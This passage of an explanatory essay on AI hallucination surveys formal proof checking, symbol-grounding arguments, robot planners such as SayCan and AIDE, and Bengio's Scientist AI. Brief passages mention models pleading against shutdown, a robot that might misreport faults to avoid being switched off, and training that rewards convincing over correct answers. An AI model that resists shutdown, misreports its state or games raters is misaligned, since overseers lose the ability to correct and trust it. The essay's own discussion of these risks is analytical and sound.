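A claim has to be expressible in Lean before a system can prove it. Browning and colleagues rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean for all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics* published from 2020 to mid-2026. They wrote formal versions of 36 of the 40 easiest theorems and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. Lean's library, Mathlib, still lacks many basic definitions, so theorems in some fields, including symplectic geometry, are often impossible to state.

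Once the definitions exist, formalising a proof is much faster than it used to be. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that a person needs about a week to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. OpenAI formalised its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in 17 hours. By 2 October 2026, developers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. The main shortage now is of careful definitions and statements.

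### Turning a company policy into logic

Amazon sells a similar check for business rules. Its Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock, a cloud service that companies use to run language models. The service converts a customer's written policy into formal rules. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces a guide in which Amazon advises customers to test these rules on example answers and correct any faulty rules with annotations. The service then checks a model's answers against the rules.

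Suppose an insurance policy reads "We cover water damage if you report it within 30 days", and a chatbot tells a customer who waited 45 days that the damage is covered. The formal rule might be

covered ↔ (water damage and days ≤ 30)

where ↔ means "if and only if". The customer's claim fails the right-hand side, so the chatbot's answer contradicts the rule and the check rejects it.

But a translator could read "if" literally and write an arrow in one direction only:

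(water damage and days ≤ 30) → covered

This rule doesn't cover what happens after 45 days, so the chatbot's answer doesn't contradict it. A check for contradictions would accept the answer, but a stricter check that requires the answer to follow from the rules would reject it. In everyday English "if" often means "only if", so someone who knows the business has to decide which meaning applies in the policy.

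Amazon Web Services claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and it repeated the 99% figure in June 2026. The company is describing its own product, and "up to" suggests a best case. The figure also doesn't measure how many false answers get through, since a checker could recognise 99% of correct answers and still approve many wrong ones. An independent test would need to measure how often the checker rejects correct answers and how often it approves wrong ones, using policies that Amazon didn't choose.

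The 99% claim also seems at odds with Amazon's promise of "provable assurance". Logical deduction is exact, so most of the remaining errors probably come from translating the policy or the answer into logic. AWS acknowledges that the method needs precise rules and can't handle ambiguous situations, future events or matters of judgement.

### Which other facts can a program prove?

Mathematics suits this method because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so nobody has to observe anything. A theorem also doesn't go out of date. Most mathematical terms have exact definitions, and checking a formal proof is mechanical even when finding one takes years. Some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, but a system can abstain on those.

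Formal proof can also settle some questions about software. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* uses Lean to verify a fast method of multiplying large numbers, and Harmonic's Aristotle wrote much of the proof. A program can also determine exactly whether a chess position is checkmate, or whether a timetable puts two classes in the same room at the same time.

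Tax and insurance are mixed cases. A program can prove what someone owes on an income of €40,000, but not that they earned that amount. If the customer in the insurance example gives the wrong date, the program can produce a valid proof that the damage is covered when it isn't.

Most of the facts people ask chatbots about, like the income and the date, can't be derived from axioms. A programmer could add an axiom that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but then a proof of that date, like an answer from the Licensing Oracle, would be only as reliable as the data someone had entered.

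## What is the least connection to the world that a language model would need?

Every check described so far compares a sentence with other symbols, such as a triple, a document or a set of axioms. Someone had to measure the river or write the contract before a program could make the comparison. Some researchers think that models will keep making things up until their words have their own connection to the world. Whether they are right depends on how much connection is enough, and on whether a speaker whose words refer to things is more likely to say something true about them.

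### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every word she looks up is defined by more Chinese words, so she could memorise the whole dictionary without learning which word means "horse". The definitions mean something only to people who already know some Chinese. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how the meanings of symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of depending on the people who read its output.

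*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same objection to text, since words are symbols too. Harnad proposed to solve the problem from the bottom up, by connecting the names of categories to what the senses detect. For example, a child can learn "ochre" if someone shows her things that are and aren't ochre until she can sort new things correctly. Words learned this way can then help define others.

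The philosopher John Searle made a more pessimistic argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering Chinese notes in Chinese. His answers look fluent from outside, but he doesn't understand them. Searle thought that connecting the room to cameras and microphones would not help. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that their signals would give the man "just more Chinese".

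*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) argues that Searle conceded too much to computers, because the man in his Chinese room understands his instructions and knows that Chinese is a language, while a computer does neither. The paper concludes that symbol manipulation can't produce intentions even in a machine that interacts with its surroundings. If that is right, no connection to the world would be enough. Harnad thought the symbol grounding problem was solvable, and on his view it makes sense to ask how many words need a direct connection to the world.

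### The smallest set of words that can define the rest

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) makes this question precise by treating a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. A set of words is a *grounding set* if someone who knows them could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order.

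Here is a dictionary of six words. Like Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, it counts only content words, and ignores words such as "not" and "that".

| Word | Definition | Words the learner must already know |
|---|---|---|
| hot | not cold | cold |
| cold | not hot | hot |
| water | ice that is not cold | ice, cold |
| ice | water that is cold | water, cold |
| steam | water that is hot | water, hot |
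| fog | steam that is cold | steam, cold |

No definition uses "fog", so nobody needs it to learn another word, and we can remove it. Now no remaining definition uses "steam", so we can remove that too. The other four words each help to define a remaining word, so they form the *kernel*.

The kernel's *core* consists of "hot" and "cold", which define each other and depend on no other words. A learner who knows only the core is stuck, because she needs "ice" to learn "water" and "water" to learn "ice". Kernel words outside the core, such as these two, are *satellites*.

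Only circles of definitions can stop a learner. This dictionary has two, hot–cold and water–ice. If she knows no word in a circle, she can't learn any of them, because each definition contains another word she doesn't know. If she knows at least one word in every circle, she can always find an unknown word whose definition she fully understands, and learn it.

The smallest grounding set therefore has two words, one from each circle. Someone who knows "cold" and "water" can learn "hot" and "ice", then "steam", then "fog". Three other pairs also work. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call a smallest grounding set a *MinSet*.

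Real dictionaries contain a huge number of overlapping circles. Finding the smallest set of words that includes at least one from each circle is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found MinSets for two small dictionaries. For two large ones, they ran computations for several days and found sets that were almost as small as possible.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Core | MinSet | MinSet as share of words |
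|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

Someone who knew the right 373 words could in principle learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary from its definitions alone. The Cambridge and Longman editors wrote for people with limited English and meant to define everything with about 2,000 familiar words. They didn't always keep to this, but fewer than a quarter as many words would have been enough to learn the rest from.

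Each dictionary has a vast number of equally small MinSets, and each combines core words with satellites. On average, people learn core words earlier than other words and use them more often, while satellites tend to be more concrete. This is roughly what we would expect if children learn some words from experience and use them to learn the rest, but the differences are modest and we can't tell from the data what causes them.

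### What the 1% figure leaves out

The calculation uses only the first meaning of each word and ignores grammar. It also treats definitions as adequate, when most are approximate. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues give "round red fruit" as a definition of "apple", but that also fits a cherry. They think that almost certainly no one learns one MinSet from experience and everything else from definitions. They are more confident that a learner must get some words from experience before definitions can help.

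The size of the minimal set is also less certain than the table suggests. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper from the same group, described minimal sets about as large as the core, and a core about half the size of the kernel. Minimal sets would then be roughly 5% of a dictionary.

If the idea carries over to language models, engineers would need to connect only a few hundred or a few thousand words to cameras and other sensors. Connecting even one word could take a lot of work, though. A detector for "water" has to recognise a puddle, a glass of water and the sea, and a detector for "misfortune" would be much harder to build.

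Dictionaries list very few people, which is a more serious problem for factual questions because a lot of hallucinations are about people. A robot with sensors for every word in a MinSet still couldn't tell who "Adam Tauman Kalai" is, let alone when he was born. It would have to get the name from someone who knows him, or from a text that somebody wrote about him. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether text can provide such a connection.

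### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from linguistic form alone. They define form as the visible or audible signs of language, and meaning as the relation between those signs and what a speaker intends to communicate.

In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in place of the other. Small talk goes well. Then the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for advice on building it, but the octopus has no idea how ropes or coconuts behave. Later, when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some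 sticks, the octopus is "useless," as anotherpanacea puts it in *Denotation Without Answerability*.

A chatbot today would probably give much better advice about the catapult than the octopus, because its training text contains many descriptions of catapults, ropes and bears. Bender and Koller can answer that the chatbot is only recombining what people with hands and eyes have written. But if they would hold their view however good the advice was, their argument isn't about performance, and the octopus's failure with the catapult isn't evidence for their view.

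Piantadosi and Hill replied in 2022 that a lot of meaning comes from *conceptual role*, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. For instance, anyone who understands "mother" can infer from "Ann is Bob's mother" that Bob is Ann's child. A model can learn that inference from text. The learner of Chinese could therefore get a little meaning from the dictionary. She could work out that two words are opposites, though not which one means "hot".

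### What assertions can reveal

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) treat part of this dispute mathematically. Writers often assert that two expressions have the same value, as when a programmer writes a test that the length of "cat" equals 3. Merrill and colleagues ask how much a system could learn if it could check any two expressions in a given context for equality.

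The system could learn a great deal about simple arithmetic. It lists all possible expressions, from the shortest up, and checks whether "1 + 3" equals each one in turn. The first match is "4", so it uses "4" to represent "1 + 3", and it does the same for "2 + 2". The system can therefore sort every expression by value without error, even if it has never counted anything.

This method works when an expression has the same value everywhere, but it fails when the value depends on a variable. For example, "*x* + 1" equals 6 after "*x* = 5" and 3 after "*x* = 2". Two expressions with variables have the same meaning only if their values match in every context, and there can be infinitely many contexts to check. Merrill and colleagues construct languages with variables for which no program can sort expressions by meaning in this way.

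English has many expressions that change with context, including "she", "here" and "the president". But the negative result, like the diagonal arguments discussed earlier, is about specially constructed languages, and it doesn't prove that English is one of them. Real text also contains much more than statements of equality, although many of its statements are wrong. The positive result is limited too, because it gives the system only the relations between expressions. Piantadosi and Hill, unlike Bender and Koller, would count those relations as an important part of meaning.

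### Reference through other speakers

People also use many words for things they have never encountered and couldn't recognise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and a speaker centuries later can use it to refer to the same person, even if most of her beliefs about him are false.

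In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this tradition to language models. If ants happened to trace the word "Aristotle" in the sand, it would refer to nobody, because the marks have no connection to earlier uses of the name. A model's use of "Aristotle" is connected to earlier uses, because the model was trained on text by people who were part of the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this gives good reason to think that models' words can refer.

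On this view, text-only models may already have all the connection to the world they need. The main doubt is whether a word's history is enough by itself. A person who picks up a name usually intends to use it for whoever the previous speaker meant, and it is unclear whether a model has such an intention. But the case for requiring sensors looks much weaker, because Putnam's eyesight played no part in connecting his word "elm" to elms.

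This view also explains how a model can hallucinate about someone. When a model gives the wrong birthday for Kalai, it says something false about him only if the name refers to him. If the model's words referred to nothing, the sentence would be neither true nor false, and calling it an error would be strange. Critics of models can avoid this problem by saying that the reader provides the reference.

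### Grounding through training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) ask Harnad's question about the vectors a language model uses to represent words. They distinguish five senses of "grounding", which Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, summarize as sensorimotor, communicative, epistemic, relational and referential. The problem concerns referential grounding, the capacity to pick out particular things in the world.

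Mollo and Millière use a theory on which an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process gave it the function of doing so. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but nothing selected them for that function. A fuel gauge meets both conditions, because the needle moves with the amount of fuel and the manufacturer put it there for that reason.

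A model's internal states carry information about the world, because what people write depends partly on how the world is. The second condition, that carrying this information is their function, is harder to meet. Pretraining reinforces states that help predict text, so one could argue that their function is to track text and that they track the world only as a side effect. Mollo and Millière think a model can meet the condition without a body or a camera. In their view, reinforcement learning from human feedback can supply the function, because raters can reward answers for being right about the world. They also suggest that pretraining alone may be enough in some limited domains.

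The weak point is that a rater who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one rewards convincing answers. The three-way reward of Wei and colleagues, described earlier, would be a better example because it depends on an answer key. The key is also text, but if it is accurate, training favours states that help the model get the facts right. On this account, the least connection a model needs is feedback that depends on the facts, which is also what one would want for reducing errors.

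### The case that models only borrow their grounding

Floridi and colleagues reject all of this. They argue that language models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded, and don't solve even part of it.

They describe two routes from a user's situation, *h*, to claims about the world. On the first, the user consults reliable sources and interprets them, which leads to a set of claims, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). On the second, the user writes a prompt and interprets the model's output, which leads to another set, *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model hallucinates whenever the second set isn't contained in the first:

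*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊄ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

Suppose reliable sources support the claims that Paris is the capital of France and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A model that states only the first claim is incomplete but sound. If it adds that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, it hallucinates.

The definition also covers ambiguous prompts. If several situations could lead a user to type the same words, the safe answer contains only what is correct in all of them. Someone who asks for the length of Abrams Creek might mean the one in Tennessee or the one in Virginia. No single length is safe, so the system should ask which creek the user means.

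Floridi and colleagues' argument about grounding depends on one further arrow, from people to the world, which stands for experience. People can check "Paris is the capital of France" against France. The model's route from training text to finished answer has no such arrow. They argue that a model therefore learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France.

Floridi and colleagues apply this argument to each rival view. Even if a model's concepts stand in the right relations to each other, as Piantadosi and Hill say, the model lacks the experience and shared norms that ground those relations in people. Even if a model's internal states track the world, as Mollo and Millière say, they do so only because the people who wrote the training text tracked it first. Floridi and colleagues say that images don't help either, since a digital photograph is another representation that people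 made with a device.

This last claim makes their standard very demanding. A retina also turns light into signals, and the brain receives only signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have "experiential" access to the world, while robots only process sensor data. But this turns the question into one about consciousness, which is much harder to settle than whether the word "Paris" refers to Paris.

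Floridi and colleagues also accept that people can rely on what others know. Someone who reads on Wikipedia that Paris is the capital of France benefits from authors who have visited the city, read reliable documents, or belong to a "community of knowers". Most of what people know about distant places and the past comes this way. Relying on others therefore can't by itself disqualify a model, and the disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen is mainly about who belongs to the community. Floridi and colleagues think a member must be able to make commitments and answer for them, which a model can't do.

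They infer from the lack of grounding that hallucination is inevitable, but this doesn't follow from their own definition. Under that definition, a system that returns only claims from *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) and otherwise stays silent never hallucinates, even without grounding. They mention refusals only as a possible extension of the framework. They also acknowledge that a false claim can pass their test if the sources people rely on are wrong.

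### Evidential closure

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, and How to Get (Evidential) Closure*, Bouyamourn (2023) specifies a system that doesn't hallucinate. Everything it outputs must be synonymous with some claim for which it has evidence. He calls this condition evidential closure.

An ordinary model doesn't meet this requirement because its training data contains sentences without any record of which are true. Imagine two worlds in which people write the same pages. In one the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and in the other it opened in 1923 and everyone got the date wrong. Training on those pages would produce the same model in both worlds, so the model can't learn from the text alone whether the date is right.

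Bouyamourn describes three kinds of learning that would be needed to meet the condition in full. Suppose a system watches a ferry wharf through a camera:

- *Perceptual learning* takes it from the camera's signals to the state of the world, in this case a ferry at the wharf.
- *Extensional learning* connects sentences to such states. The system learns that "The ferry is at the wharf" is true in this state and false once the ferry leaves.
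- *Intensional learning* connects sentences to their synonyms, so that the system can also say "The ferry has docked".

The first two give the system something true to say, and the third lets it say this in more than one way. If the camera is dirty and the system mistakes a barge for a ferry, its claim will be false even though it is based on evidence.

A text-only model can do only the third kind of learning by itself. People have to do the other two and give it a set of validated sentences, and its output must be synonymous with something in that set. Bouyamourn's procedure, Learn-Babble-Prune, generates many candidate sentences and rejects those that are not synonymous with the evidence. This is an output gate that uses sentences instead of triples, so it has the same weaknesses as the gates described earlier.

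Synonymy is also a very strict requirement. If the evidence is that the bridge opened in 1932, the system may output "1932 was the year the bridge opened" but not "the bridge opened before 1950", because that means something different, even though it follows from the evidence. A more practical version would allow anything the evidence entails. The system could then correctly answer where the Acharistsqali's water ends up, but the checker would have to recognise valid inferences as well as paraphrases.

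This specification requires no sensors for a system that works only with text. The least connection such a system needs is a set of validated claims, and people make the contact with the world when they validate them.

### "Minimal concern"

Ackermann and Emanuilov think evidence is not enough. In the last part of their September 2025 paper, they suggest giving models "minimal concern structures", an artificial counterpart to Heidegger's idea that things matter to us. They write that these structures would not need a biological body. They might be drives, maps of what objects are good for, or pressures from the situation, and would make some continuations of a text more salient than others. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect this to anchor language in relevance and not only in fluency.

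The proposal for minimal grounding describes no implementation or test, so it is unclear what would count as building it. The easiest version to imagine is a map of what things are used for, which could record that umbrellas keep off rain and sunscreen doesn't. It could block a story in which a man reaches for sunscreen because rain is forecast, but it would be a small knowledge graph, and nothing in it would matter to the system.

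If a reward counts as a drive, every model trained by reinforcement learning has already had one, and the models that lost a point for each wrong answer had a drive to avoid falsehood. If that is enough for minimal concern, transformers can have it, which undermines the claim that hallucination is part of their architecture. Otherwise, Ackermann and Emanuilov need to say what else is required. One possibility is that the system's ability to keep running must depend on what it does, as with a robot that has to find its charger before its battery is empty.

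A fair test would compare two systems with the same training text, facts and architecture, except that only one would have the proposed structure of concern. If the theory is right, that system should make fewer false statements at the same coverage, and the improvement should be greatest for errors about time, tone and the use of objects. If it only abstained more often or wrote more relevant answers, that would not support the theory.

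A system with something at stake might even be less reliable, because caring about an outcome is one of the main reasons people lie or believe what suits them. A robot with a drive to keep running would have a reason to misreport a fault that might lead someone to switch it off. Ackermann and Emanuilov classify a model's pleas against shutdown as hallucinations because the model has nothing at stake. Giving it real stakes might make some of those pleas accurate, but it is hard to see how this would help it get facts such as dates right.

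### Grounded speakers who say false things

Grounding doesn't ensure truth, because people's words refer to things on every theory described here, and people still lie, guess and misremember. A witness who saw a green car can be certain that it was blue. She couldn't be wrong about the car if her word "car" didn't refer to cars.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) lists the lack of grounded meaning among the differences between models and people. But it also notes that scientists have often proposed elegant explanations that turned out to be false. According to the paper, new evidence, experiments, logical scrutiny and debate help people correct these mistakes, and models lack these safeguards unless developers add tools or human oversight. This suggests that the difference in reliability comes largely from checking, which developers can add to a system without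 first settling what its words refer to.

Proof assistants suggest that a system can be reliable with no referential grounding. Like the man in Searle's room, Lean's kernel applies rules to symbols according to their shape. It has no contact with numbers or anything else, yet it is far more reliable than a mathematician at telling whether a proof is valid. The program mentioned earlier that copies opening dates from a register is a simpler example.

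Someone still has to connect the symbols to what they are about. Otherwise the result may be a valid proof of the wrong statement, like the one about *n* − 5 in the previous section. In such a system, the people who write the statements and read the results supply the reference, and the program needs none of its own.

This arrangement works only for facts that someone has already recorded, such as theorems, opening dates and the terms of a contract. To make a supported claim about a stack of crates that nobody has described, or a ferry that left the wharf a minute ago, a system needs either a sensor or a report from someone who is there.

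## Does perception, action or an explicit world model make answers more truthful?

A system with a camera could see whether a ferry has left the wharf. Some researchers go further and expect a system that perceives, acts or models the world to make fewer false statements in general. The best evidence comes from robots and mostly concerns what a robot can do at a given moment.

### "Curved semantic space"

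Ackermann and Emanuilov want to replace the transformer's "flat" space of meanings with a "curved semantic space", in which temporal order, causal regularities and affordances (what objects can be used for) would rule out some continuations in advance. "Curved" is still a metaphor, because they give no equations and leave prototypes to future work.

The simplest way to implement a curved space would be to multiply the probability of each continuation by a second number, *c*, for how possible it is in the situation:

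score = *p*(continuation, given the text) × *c*(continuation, given the situation)

If *c* can only be 0 or 1, this is the masking described earlier. Allowing values in between lets the system treat an event as unlikely without banning it.

Something still has to supply *c*. To rule out Galileo as Aristotle's teacher, a program would need both men's dates and a way to recognise when a sentence describes them meeting. It would also need to tell whether the text presents the meeting as fact, because a time-travel novel could include one. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves want models to answer questions such as whether a glass would have shattered if nobody had dropped it, which requires describing events that didn't happen.

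In another of their examples, a man gets sick after swimming in a lake, and the question is whether the lake made him ill. Temporal order rules out that the illness caused the swim, but it doesn't settle whether the lake caused the illness. Such constraints would rule out almost nothing for many hallucinations. For example, they would stop a model from giving 30 February as Kalai's birthday, but not 3 July.

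Curvature may also not require a new architecture. In the shutdown experiment described earlier, the prompt of an ordinary transformer included a reminder that the model has no self. Ackermann and Emanuilov say this reminder added "external ontological curvature" because it removed some continuations.

### Multiplying usefulness by feasibility

Robot engineers have built a version of *c* for actions. When someone asks for help with a spilled drink, a language model may reply "I can vacuum that up for you", which is false if the robot it speaks for has no vacuum cleaner. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) describes SayCan, a system that takes the robot's abilities into account at every step.

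The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The language model estimates how likely each skill's description is to come next in a plan for the request. A second network, the value function, uses the robot's camera image to estimate the chance that the skill would succeed right now. The system multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. These steps repeat until the best option is "done".

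Suppose there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model scores picking up the sponge higher than finding one, but the robot goes to find one first. Once the sponge is in view, the value function's estimate for picking it up rises, and the robot selects that skill next.

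Ahn and colleagues justify the product by assuming that a skill makes no progress on the request if it fails, and makes progress if it succeeds and was the right one to choose. The chance of progress is then the chance that the skill succeeds times the chance that it was the right choice. The value function learns the chance of success from attempts that earn 1 point for success and nothing for failure. The estimate of whether the skill was the right choice is less reliable, because the probability of its description as text is only a rough guide to that.

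They tested SayCan in a mock kitchen on 101 instructions, using Google's PaLM as the language model. Three people judged whether each plan would achieve what the user had asked for. The table compares SayCan with the language model's scores alone, and with a method that lets the model write freely and then matches each step to the most similar skill:

| Type of instruction | Number | SayCan | Language scores alone | Free writing, then matching |
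|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Spelled-out wording | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Dependent on the robot's situation | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Written by members of the public | 15 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

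SayCan's feasibility estimates helped most when the right plan depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. In these cases SayCan planned correctly 7 times out of 11, and the language model alone only twice. When the instruction spelled out the task, the estimates made no difference. Overall, they raised the share of good plans from 67% to 84%, which is less than the near doubling of performance that Ahn and colleagues report in their introduction.

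The value function caused 35% of the errors, including most of the failures on instructions that depended on the robot's situation. The language model caused the other 65%, often by stopping too early. Good plans could also fail when the robot carried them out, and it completed only 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, 81% of the plans were good and the robot completed 60% of the tasks.

SayCan has no proper way to abstain. It always picks the skill with the highest product of language-model score and estimated feasibility, even if every product is tiny, though a minimum score would be easy to add. A high language-model score can also outweigh a low feasibility estimate, since 0.99 × 0.1 is more than 0.01 × 0.9. And the robot can't do tasks that require a skill outside its list, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

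### From whole skills to single tokens

*Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applies the same product to each token, so the robot no longer needs a fixed list of commands. The feasibility estimate must therefore work on unfinished commands. After "pick up", it should be high if the robot can pick up at least one object. Once the command names an object, it should stay high only if the robot can pick up that object.

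In the hardest simulated maze, an agent with an ungrounded language model succeeded 54% of the time. With the product rule, the success rate rose to 78% when the system chose the best token at each step, and to 88% when it kept and compared several candidate commands. Commands, like the masked names of cities on the Danube, are easier for a system to judge when more of the text is available.

In a real kitchen, the method and SayCan both produced good plans 85% of the time when the request named the object. For vague requests, such as "bring me the fruit", 58% of the method's plans were good, compared with 33% of SayCan's. An object detector supplied the second factor here. The detector worked best when the language model could switch it on and off, because it had not been trained on robot data.

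The mathematical argument for the product assumes that, once the plan is fixed, the request gives no further information about the room. This isn't strictly true, since someone who asks for help with a spill has probably spilled something. The argument also assumes that all commands are equally common. The product is therefore an approximation of the probability of a good plan, though the results suggest that it works reasonably well.

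Huang and colleagues also used hand-written safety rules. One gives a near-zero score to any command that contains the word "knife" or "red", because knives and red boxes count as hazards in their test. The rule checks only the words of a command, not what the robot would do, so a command to move an apple away from a knife would score as badly as a command to pick up the knife.

These studies leave open whether anyone can build a general grounding function that works outside a particular kitchen or maze. Such a function would have to estimate whether statements like "Kalai was born in autumn" are true, which a robot can't learn from physical tasks such as picking up a sponge.

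### Robots that go and look

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that still uses the product rule, multiplying a usefulness score from a language model by a feasibility score. The planner calculates each step's feasibility in the situation it predicts after the earlier steps. This matters when one step makes the next possible, such as moving a box off a lid before lifting the lid.

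Other recent planners use affordances differently. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE, a system for vague requests such as "I want to crack walnuts". OpenAI's GPT-5 rates requests and tools on 19 dimensions of what a tool can do. AIDE finds stored requests with similar ratings, then compares the objects in view with pictures of the tools that suited those requests.

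If the best match scores above 0.85, AIDE uses that object. If the score is lower, it treats the evidence as insufficient and explores. It moves closer if the tool may be in view but too far away to recognise, and otherwise searches places where the tool might be hidden. In one test, the robot found a cold Coke in a fridge.

The table shows the results on 200 computer-generated scenes and 200 real photographs:

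| System | Right tool chosen, generated / real | Good plan when the tool was not detectable, generated / real |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 94.5% / 95.0% | 64.0% / 65.0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 50.5% / 78.0% | 12.0% / 10.0% |
| SayCan | 42.5% / 59.0% | Not supported |

Xu and colleagues wrote the test themselves, and its design may favour AIDE. They generated 1,500 requests, kept the 1,368 whose ratings best fitted their clusters, and drew the test requests from those. Even so, the last column shows a real advantage to being able to act. A chatbot that lacks evidence can guess or abstain, while a robot can also go and get it. Retrieval systems that keep searching for documents do something similar.

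### What images add

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, but it still writes its answer one token at a time. It can therefore produce intrinsic hallucinations by following language patterns that conflict with the picture. For example, it may mention a mouse when shown a desk with a keyboard and no mouse, because descriptions of desks often include one. It may also say that a dog has four legs when an edited photograph shows five.

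GPT-5's results in the table show that having an image of the room does not ensure a good plan. GPT-5 had an image every time, but when the tool was not detectable it produced a good plan in only about one case in nine. The table's figures are not hallucination rates, because a plan can also fail by sending the robot to the wrong place. However, Xu and colleagues attribute some of AIDE's remaining failures to hallucinations by GPT-5, and they had to remove hallucinated results by hand when they built their store of examples.

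Images could make answers more truthful in two ways. A current image is evidence for claims about what it shows. Training on images might also improve a model's answers when there is no image, for example about the colour of an unripe lemon.

To measure the second effect, researchers would have to train two models of the same size on the same text and give only one of them images. They could then compare errors at equal coverage, separately for facts that a photograph can show and facts that it can't. The robot studies don't answer this question because they measure plans rather than statements of fact.

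### Scientist AI

A general grounding function for statements would estimate how likely any claim is to be true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build something close to this at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI. He and his colleagues proposed it as "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In that version, a world model generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference component uses the theories to assign probabilities to possible answers.

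*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed design. Its main component, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns a probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities for this sentence, but they measure how likely the words are as text.

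The difference would come from the training data, which a process called contextualization would sort into two kinds of record before training. Measurements, results of computer programs and proven theorems would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record that someone made a claim, with its source and date. A web page that says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 would enter the data as "this page says the bridge opened in 1923". The Predictor would have to work out separately whether the bridge did open that year.

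Suppose ten web pages give the year as 1923 and two newspapers give it as 1932. Assume that no other year is possible, that the two years are equally likely at first, and that each source is right 80% of the time. Each independent source then multiplies the odds for its year by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If all twelve are independent, the odds for 1923 are 4¹⁰ to 4², or about 65,000 to 1.

But if the ten pages all copied one mistaken article, they count as a single source, and the probability of 1923 is then 20% (odds of 4 to 16). An ordinary language model learns mainly that "1923" is the more common continuation. A system that treats the pages as claims to explain can also model why they agree.

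An Explainer component would propose such explanations, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one is and average over them. If the Predictor gave the copying explanation a probability of 95%, the probability of 1923 would be 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 24%. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe this arrangement as a creative generator that a neutral estimator holds accountable.

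*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that a world model of this kind could start with a high probability for the known laws of physics. That would give "curved semantic space" a fairly precise meaning. A claim that breaks those laws would start with a very low probability, which strong evidence could still raise.

The design also tries to remove an incentive to give false answers that please people. Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so a rater who likes a convincing mistake could not make it more probable. LawZero also wants to prevent the Predictor from making its own forecasts come true. It gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make himself right.

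### Where Scientist AI could still be wrong

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if it reports what its evidence and assumptions imply. They say it can still be mistaken if the data are insufficient or its starting assumptions are bad.

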